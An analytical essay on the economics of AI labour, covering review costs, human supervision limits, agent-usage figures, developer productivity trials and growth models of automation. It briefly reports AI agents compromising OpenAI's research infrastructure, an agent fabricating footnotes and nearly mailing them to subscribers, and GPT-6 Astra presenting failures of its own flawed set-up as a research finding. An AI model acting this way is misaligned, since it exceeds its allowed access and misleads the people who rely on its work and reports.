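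The success rate depends on how good the work has to be. An MIT study described in Fortune (2026) graded AI work on a scale where 7 was adequate and 9 was superior. Models from late 2025 did at least adequate work on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing superior work never exceeded 50%, however much time they had. With the other numbers unchanged, an accepted result would cost $28.20 at a 65% success rate and $36.67 at 50%.

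The formula also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. It is often less likely to, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. If a person does the task after one failed attempt, the average cost is $18.33 + 0.2 × $80, or $34.33.

The formula also leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses. If 1% of accepted results contain an error that costs $2,000 to fix, the expected cost rises by $20 per result, which nearly doubles it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a trial that came close to such an error. An agent copying an article to a newsletter site had made up the footnotes, and its cursor then hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The researcher was watching and stepped in before anything was sent.

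Other errors affect a whole company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In August it further restricted its Astra models because of signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning with those models fell by 59% in a week, though work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Such costs don't rise in proportion to the number of tasks, so a charge per task represents them poorly.

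### How review limits the number of digital workers

Ten minutes of review per attempt also sets a limit on quantity. One supervisor can check six attempts an hour, of which 4.8 pass, so a person who does nothing but review can oversee at most 4.8 digital workers. If a company adds chips without adding reviewers, finished work piles up unchecked. In general, with m minutes of review per attempt and a success rate p,

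accepted results per supervisor per hour = 60 × p / m

The company in the earlier examples has enough compute to run 10 million digital workers, but on work like this it would need about 2.1 million full-time reviewers. If the roughly 10,000 employees of the leading AI laboratories all reviewed full-time, they could cover the output of only 48,000 digital workers. An AI workforce could therefore be a thousand times larger than the laboratories' staff, as in many fast-takeoff arguments, only if people checked just a tiny fraction of its work.

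Longer tasks raise the limit if review time grows more slowly than task length. If an eight-hour task takes 40 minutes to review and 80% of attempts pass, an hour of review yields 9.6 hours' worth of accepted work, twice as much as before. A company can also check only a sample of results. If it checks one in ten, a supervisor can cover 60 attempts an hour, but at an 80% success rate about 18% of the delivered work will be wrong. At a 99% success rate, 0.9% will be wrong. Spot checks are a good substitute for full review only when the model is reliable or errors do little harm.

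### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how many agents people run. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June the ratio was below one. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the 90th-percentile researcher used more than $7,000.

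The figure of 3.1 measures how long the agents ran, so it is closer to a count of concurrent agents than of digital workers. Over six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The exact share is open to doubt because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

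These figures are consistent with supervision limiting the use of agents, but other causes could explain them too. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. If most users only lack practice, the ratio could rise quickly without any change in the models. OpenAI also names compute as a constraint, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

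OpenAI reports that its average engineer had moved most of their AI use from ChatGPT to the coding agent Codex by December 2025. Lawyers, finance staff and recruiters switched later, around April 2026, but much faster. From November 2025 to June 2026, the median person's use grew 56-fold in research and 13-fold in the legal department. Later adopters probably had lower set-up costs because the tools had improved and their colleagues already knew how to use them. But OpenAI makes the tools and its employees have unusually easy access to them, so the change will probably be slower at most companies. Token counts also measure use, and use may grow much faster than useful work.

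### Tests on one organisation's real work

Epoch AI has tested models three times on tasks its own staff do. In the first trial, in February 2026, a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 survey results and asked for an article about them. After two rounds of feedback totalling about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start from scratch, and reviewing it had taken time without saving any.

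Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October test was larger, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to employees. Epoch AI would still have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer would have to check the set-up as well as the conclusions to catch this.

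A score of 65% is the share of criteria that an average output met, so it shouldn't be used as the success rate in the cost formula. Epoch AI would have accepted none of the outputs unchanged, and a success rate of zero makes the cost of a finished result infinite. The output may still be valuable as a draft. If a person needs 40 minutes to check and repair the draft of a one-hour task, the total is $58.33 ($5 for the draft and $53.33 for the person's time), which is 27% less than the $80 wage. But the AI is then assisting a human worker and shouldn't be counted as a digital worker.

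In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

The test somewhat understates AI's abilities over time, because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The organisation now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. The sample is also narrow, since it consists of eleven tasks from one research group.

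Broader tests give very different results. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects, the best agent completed 2.5% to a professional standard in late 2025, and results were still under 5% by mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Models have improved since then. Differences in difficulty and grading explain part of the gap, but both tests leave out much of the integration work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both are well defined and relatively self-contained. In a real job, someone first has to work out what the task is and find the relevant files.

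### Trials with software developers

A controlled trial can measure how much human time AI saves after subtracting the time people spend on prompting, waiting and review. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each. The times they reported included making any changes that reviewers asked for.

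Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The result applies to experienced developers working on large projects with strict standards, using models from early 2025. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times may be the more lasting finding, since so much other evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people.

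METR, which ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others found it hard to report how long a task took, because they worked on something else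 while an agent ran. The same problem affects any attempt to measure supervision time when one person looks after several agents at once.

Other evidence suggests larger gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people put the increase in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and in their speed at 3 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

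Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours, or at least three ordinary workdays, without AI. One person could still produce this much in a day while spending ten minutes reviewing each hour's worth of work, because reviewing 24 hours' worth would take four hours. However, AI models supplied the time estimates, and the exceptional days are weak evidence of average output.

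### The productivity J-curve

Set-up costs can also make a useful technology look unproductive in economic statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that companies adopting a general-purpose technology have to invest in new procedures, training and ways of organising work. National accounts count the labour this takes as an input but miss most of what it produces, because the company doesn't sell it.

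A hypothetical firm employs 100 people who each produce $100,000 a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten people may have created something worth $1 million. The next year all 100 return to production and sales reach $12 million. Measured productivity is then a third higher than the year before, but 20% higher than before the redesign. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

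The three economists estimated that counting the hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official level. A similar gap could exist for AI now, so weak productivity statistics are poor evidence that AI can't do the work. But the statistics would also be weak if companies were spending heavily on something that never paid off, so an early dip doesn't guarantee the later rise described by the J-curve.

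### Moving people to other tasks

When AI takes over a task, the people who did it contribute most to the economy if they can move to work that AI can't do. *GATE* lets users choose between two extreme assumptions about this movement. Under the default setting, people move instantly and at no cost. Under the alternative, each worker has skills for only one task and can never leave it, so the number of people on each task changes only with population.

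The choice matters more as digital workers become more plentiful. The table applies *GATE*'s default elasticity between tasks to an economy that starts with the same number of people on each task, and shows how much AI multiplies total labour input:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Digital workers per original human worker on those tasks | People move freely | People can't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
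| 50% | 1,000 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 200 | 31 |

In the last row, if workers can move freely between tasks, ten times as many work on the tasks AI can't do, where labour is then scarce, as when nobody can move. Without movement, nine-tenths of the workforce stays on tasks where each person works alongside AI labour equivalent to a thousand people and adds almost nothing.

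Epoch AI calls the default relatively aggressive and the alternative extremely conservative. Real workers fall in between, since a translator may retrain as a teacher, but this takes a few years and some money. *GATE* leaves out such cases because they make its planner's problem much harder. The planner would have to avoid retraining people for tasks that AI would soon automate, so decisions about labour and AI investment would depend on each other. AI might make it easier for workers to switch to different kinds of work. At OpenAI, over a quarter of the work that business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, which was outside their usual jobs.

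*GATE* has one other cost that resembles set-up. Adding an amount I to a capital stock of K costs

I + a × I² / (2K)

where a is measured in years. If a is one, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 5% extra, and doubling it costs 50% extra. A similar charge applies to compute. This slows the building of chips and machines, but a company pays nothing more in *GATE* when it puts existing chips on a new task, and people never have to review the results. Adding review to such a model would mean giving each automated task its own requirement for human labour.

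Davidson instead includes part of the cost of integration in the definition of "readily", which covers only tasks that organisations could switch to AI within a year. A system that needs three years of reorganisation doesn't count yet. The production functions have no separate term for set-up or review. Davidson accounts for longer delays in a separate guess that full capability would take about three years and deployment ten. If both started from 20% of tasks and rose at a steady pace, AI would be doing only about 43% of tasks when it first became able to do them all.

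A single delay for the whole economy may suit forecasts of economic growth but could be misleading in forecasts of AI research. AI laboratories build the tools, write much of their own software and have strong reasons to adopt agents early. OpenAI's research organisation went from less than one agent-workday per human workday to more than three within about three months. A modeller could therefore assume a delay of months for research and years for the wider economy.

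### Whether AI can do the integration and checking

Most of the work of integration, supervision and reallocation consists of tasks that AI may also take over. Some of this is already happening. OpenAI reports that its agents are good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Its researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for lack of demand.

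Agents are also getting better at using ordinary software through the screen, which could spare companies from building custom integrations. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Astra still missed more than a quarter of the available score, and software companies might prefer to sell ready-made integrations anyway.

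Checking is harder to hand over to AI. Suppose the company in the first example adds an AI checker that costs $2 per attempt, passes all good results and catches three-quarters of the bad ones. If a person still reviews everything the checker passes, an accepted result costs $22.92, the same as before, because the checker costs as much as the review time it saves. If people review only a tenth of what it passes, the cost falls to $9.63 per delivered result, and one person can supervise about 70 attempts an hour instead of six. But about 5% of the delivered results will be wrong, so the change saves money only if an undetected error costs less than about $250.

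That estimate favours the checker because it assumes that serious and trivial errors are equally likely to be caught. A checker with the same blind spots as the model that did the work may miss the serious ones in particular. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra, for example, might also accept a mistake like its misread experiment. The Decoder reports that as models get stronger, their failures become harder to notice, because they meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. Mistakes would then become rarer but take longer to find, so review time might fall more slowly than the error rate.

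Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, observes that the remaining weaknesses of one of the strongest models of November 2026 are harder to describe because they no longer come down to simple errors or invented facts. A company can write an automatic check for a missing footnote much more easily than one for a chart that is accurate but too cluttered to read, like the one Fable 5.1 produced when Epoch AI asked it to design a graphic.

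## Whether AI labour can be treated as ordinary capital

Takeoff models usually let AI labour accumulate like machinery. Output is spent on chips to run digital workers, and what those workers produce is spent on more chips. This can free growth from the limits of the human population only if extra digital workers stay as useful as earlier ones, they can take over every essential task, and chip supply can keep up with spending.

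### Growth when investment buys labour

Write output as

Y = K^a × (L + W)^(1−a)

where K is machines and buildings, L is people, W is digital workers and a is the weight on machines, here 0.3. If the chips that run one digital worker cost c, then chips worth C run C/c workers. At first these workers are a small addition to the human workforce. Once they dwarf it, L makes so little difference that a modeller can drop it:

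Y = K^a × (C/c)^(1−a)

Doubling both machines and chips now doubles output. Investors looking for the best return hold 30% of their capital in machines and 70% in chips, because at that split another dollar adds the same output in either. Output is then a fixed multiple of total capital:

Y = A × (K + C), where A = a^a × ((1−a)/c)^(1−a)

A now stands for yearly output per unit of capital, not for the level of technology. If the economy saves a share s of its output, and a share d of its capital wears out each year, then

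**growth = s × A − d**

Suppose s is 30% and A is 0.5. Every $100 of capital produces $50 a year, and $15 of that goes into new capital. If $10 of the old capital wears out each year, the economy grows by 5% a year, but if $30 wears out, it shrinks by 15%. If chips wear out at 30% a year and machines at 10%, the economy still shrinks by about 7% a year, even after investors move some money from chips into machines.

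The shrinking stops once there are so few digital workers that people matter again. At those rates, investment alone would never have made W dwarf L in the first place. (Newer chips seem to fail much less often than 30% a year, so this is a pessimistic case.)

Erdil and Besiroglu used a version of this model to ask how cheap a digital worker must be for the economy to grow by more than 30% a year. If depreciation is negligible, the condition is

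c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

By this condition, the A of 0.5 in the example corresponds to a worker that costs about $72,000. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at $15,000, based on H100 prices and the estimate that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. At that cost, saving 20% of output would be enough, or 40% with 30% depreciation. If a worker needed 10^16 FLOP/s, the economy would have to save all of its output, even without depreciation.

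The $15,000 figure looks too low. It comes from dividing the cost of an H100 and its electricity by all the computing the chip does in three years, which gives the price of one year's work. The relevant price in the model is that of enough chips to supply a worker year after year. With the same inputs, that is about $19,000 for the hardware, or $38,000 with the electricity. The required saving rate becomes 23–38% without depreciation and 47–76% with it. Chips have become much cheaper for their performance since 2023, which lowers the required rate. But physical work also requires robots, and Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial systems that cost around $100,000 each. At that price per worker, the economy would have to save about three-quarters of its output.

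### Whether a million copies equal a million workers

In much ordinary production, doubling the inputs roughly doubles the output. A second claims office, staffed like the first, settles as many claims. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research is different. A second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because anyone can already use the first team's results. More researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful pieces and combine the results.

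Growth models usually assume some crowding, so that adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the speed of progress proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 3/4, so ten times as many researchers make progress 5.6 times as fast. If the number of effective researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches human research effort, technology ends up about 50 times as productive. Halving the exponent to 3/8 would cut that gain to roughly fivefold. The exponent could well fall as the workforce grows, because AI researchers might split up the most easily divided tasks first.

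Trammell's objection is that even a low exponent implies no upper limit. With enough researchers, progress could be as fast as anyone liked. But no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell therefore takes effective research to be whichever of these is smaller:

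- the labour and compute available for research
- the amount that current "parallelization technology" can put to use at once

Parallelization technology includes simulators that let engineers test many factory layouts at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of agents. Faster chips also help, because many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones to finish.

If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the ceiling never matters. If they improve more slowly, but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. So growth won't necessarily accelerate even if algorithms improve faster than research inputs, which is the central test in Tadepalli's calculation.

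Hardly anyone has tried to measure how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. METR's training contest came close, but it varied the agents' budgets rather than their number. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and finds that growth runs away within six years. According to Trammell, economists and forecasters had not yet included such a ceiling in any model of this kind.

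Copies of one model also share its blind spots. Trammell doubts that a hundred Einsteins would have advanced quantum mechanics as quickly as one Einstein and one Bohr. The loss can be very large for work that relies on independent judgement. Suppose many copies estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5. The average of n copies is then as accurate as the average of

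n / (1 + 0.5 × (n − 1))

independent workers, which is never more than two. A million such copies could still settle a million separate insurance claims, though they might make the same mistake in all of them.

Neither problem has to be permanent. Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when AI takes over research, because new copies can start with everything their colleagues know, without years of education. Developers may also learn to make copies that differ more from one another than human researchers do. But these are predictions about future systems, so a forecast that starts from today's models should count N identical copies as fewer than N researchers.

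### Tasks that still need people

Dropping L from the equation also assumes that digital workers can do everything people do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study what happens when they can't. Their economy consists of tasks that are all essential, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, of only 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share x of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

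(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work is perhaps a third of GDP, and unlimited amounts of it would raise output by about 19% (Jones and Tonetti give 18%).

"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition, because it leaves the people who did the cognitive work with nothing useful to do. If half the workforce did that work, and all of them could move to the remaining human tasks, output would rise by about 48%. Erdil and Besiroglu assume this kind of movement. If people and other resources crowd into the share f of tasks that AI can't do, the largest possible gain is (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). They also think tasks substitute for one another more easily, and prefer a σ of about 0.7 for consumers' choices. Together, the two assumptions change the answer enormously:

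| Essential tasks left to people | σ = 0.3, people stay put | σ = 0.3, people move | σ = 0.7, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 times | 7 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 2,200 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 22,000 times |

These figures assume unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. As Erdil and Besiroglu note, if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The gains also happen only once, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A 27-fold rise means growth of 39% a year if it takes ten years, but 9% a year if it takes 40.

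The evidence on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, favours neither side decisively. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that argues for 0.3, and more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They add that these estimates overstate σ because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks.

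They also point to computers. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as we would expect if σ is low. AI may be changing this. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reaches 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. Investment is not income, though, and some of it may never pay off.

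*GATE*'s default σ of 0.61 lies between the two positions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. But by the formula above, even unlimited digital workers on those tasks could raise labour input only about 2.5-fold, enough for five years of such growth. Growth can continue at that rate afterwards only if more tasks are automated. Growth at 40% automation was still 12% when Potlogea and Ho prevented people from changing tasks, made investors uncertain about how far automation could go and let AI developers capture less of the value they create.

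Jones and Tonetti also simulated the transition, with automation and research speeding each other up. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% a year by 2040. In Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that growth rate is 13%. The simulations allow more and more automation, but the shrinking set of human tasks holds growth back for decades. If 3% of tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in the calibration.

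The historical estimate behind these simulations is fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's answers to measure how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. Based on those answers, machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was actually half as fast as the answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change.

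In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030. Human labour would then no longer be the scarce input, and growth would pass 30% a year by 2040. The argument relies on trends in cognitive benchmarks, which are weaker evidence about robots, but it shows clearly that the disagreement is about timing. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines can do every task, but they expect the last tasks to take much longer.

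Erdil and Besiroglu argue that when tasks are complements, automating 1% of them each year has little effect at first and a large effect at the end, because the final steps remove the last bottlenecks. A long period of slow growth would therefore be consistent with a sudden acceleration later.

Human judgement can also limit work within a single project. In a simple model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), human effort grows in proportion to the size of the work as long as people have to make some fixed share of the decisions. If AI does ten times as many projects and that share stays the same, people have to make ten times as many decisions.

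### Whether chip supply keeps up with spending

The growth formula treats c as fixed, so doubling spending on chips doubles the number of new workers. But chipmakers may not be able to supply enough chips for them in a given year. If buyers spend twice as much and makers can produce only 30% more chips, the price per chip rises by 54%. If that price lasted, A would fall from 0.5 to 0.37, and growth in the example would drop from 5% to about 1% a year.

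Epoch AI's supply estimates show which parts are hardest to expand. Advanced packaging joins a chip's processor to its high-bandwidth memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Its capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

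AI chips already use nearly all of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so making more chips requires new plants for both. Until those plants open, new orders mostly raise prices.

These are still very fast growth rates by the standards of other capital. If the supply of chips could at least double every year, it would not prevent the economy from growing by 30%. But AI investment starts from a small base. In the example, 70% of all saving goes to chips. That is 21% of output, 15 times the share of US GDP that went to AI infrastructure in early 2026. An industry that doubles while it takes 1% of an economy's output may not be able to double when it takes 20%, since it would have to draw builders, engineers and power equipment away from the rest of the economy.

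*GATE* includes an adjustment cost that can make doubling a stock in one year 50% more expensive. This cost slows a boom much more than it slows ordinary growth. In the example, it reduces growth of 5% to 4%, while an economy that could otherwise add 100% to its capital in a year adds 73%.

Erdil and Besiroglu think slow construction is unlikely to rule out growth of 30% a year. China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% at its peak, so the world would need to grow twice as fast as China did at its peak, but it would have AI to help it build. The comparison supports their view but is incomplete, because China could copy factories and import machines that other countries had already developed.

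*GATE* illustrates the risk of leaving too much out of a model. Its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Adding investor uncertainty and the gap between private and social returns cut this to about 15% of output. Actual investment was still far lower, and Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main reason for the remaining difference. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but also that investors may see obstacles missing from the model.

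### Where AI labour has advantages over machinery

Better software raises the output of chips already in use, while better hardware helps only when new chips are bought. In a review of *GATE* published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises the model for including this difference, which Golub had not seen in earlier macroeconomic work.

Suppose software efficiency doubles in the growing economy of the first example. The same chips now run twice as many workers, and output rises by 62% (2^0.7) before anyone buys more chips. Doubling the quality of new chips would raise output by only about 10% in the first year, since most of the chips in use would still be old. The software doubling also raises A from 0.5 to 0.81, which raises the growth rate from 5% to 14%.

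Efficiency gains can even restore growth in the economy that was shrinking by 15% a year. After efficiency doubles twice, the same saving rate produces growth of 10%, despite 30% depreciation. If running models became three times as efficient each year, as recent estimates suggest, those two doublings would take about 15 months. Golub recommends checking how the results change if such progress levels off instead of continuing exponentially. A model that extends threefold yearly gains for 20 years will produce fast growth under almost any assumption about chips.

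Because copying an AI system is free, a company can also use the best-performing version for every job, whereas every new human employee has to learn the work. Digital workers can change jobs in moments if the same model does both. Shortages of AI labour on a particular task should therefore be shorter than shortages of specialised equipment, unless the task also needs a robot.

Machines doing different jobs may also learn from one another's work. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell's argument that, if they do, automating two jobs has more than twice the effect of automating one. A model that adds up the gains from each task separately would then underestimate the total, especially in the later stages of automation.

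Golub's main disagreement with *GATE* is that it treats labour as the thing that accumulates. A digital worker exists only while a program is running, and a company can start or stop it at any time. The chips and algorithms are what last. This matters for forecasting because a single stock of digital workers, with one price and one depreciation rate, hides the different ways in which chips and algorithms grow. Chips come from factories and wear out, while algorithms don't wear out and come from research, which may not speed up in proportion to spending.

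Golub also questions the assumption that σ is fixed. An AI that does routine work for an experienced lawyer may later supervise or replace that lawyer, so AI can go from complementing a person's work to substituting for it. An elasticity estimated in the first stage would then poorly predict the elasticity in the second.

### When the approximation is fair

For work that AI can already do, counting chips as labour is reasonable over a year or two, as long as the modeller uses the number of chips that makers can deliver. The formula s × A − d suits an economy in which digital workers already do nearly all essential work, and it can badly overstate growth before that point.

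| Condition | Where and for how long it is reasonable | What to change if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy adds as much work as the last | Separate, repeatable jobs, over any period; research, only while tools for dividing the work keep up | Cap effective research labour, and let spending on coordination tools raise the cap |
| Copies make independent errors | Work where each case stands alone and one shared mistake does limited harm | Count fewer independent workers, and add the cost of the same error occurring everywhere |
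| AI can do every essential task, including checking | After near-full automation, or within a narrow activity that AI already handles | Model tasks separately, with σ below one, and give each task the human labour it still needs |
| Chip supply rises in step with spending | Over several years, if factories can expand that fast; rarely within one year | Forecast chips from packaging and memory capacity, and let prices rise when demand exceeds supply |
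| Saving more than replaces worn-out capital | Wherever s × A is above d, using physical wear for d | Keep L in the equation, and use separate depreciation rates for chips and machines |
| Software efficiency stays constant | A few months | Multiply the work of the whole compatible fleet by each year's gain, and test a path that levels off |
| Workers can switch tasks at once | Digital workers on tasks that the same model can do | Add retraining time for people, and equipment costs for physical tasks |
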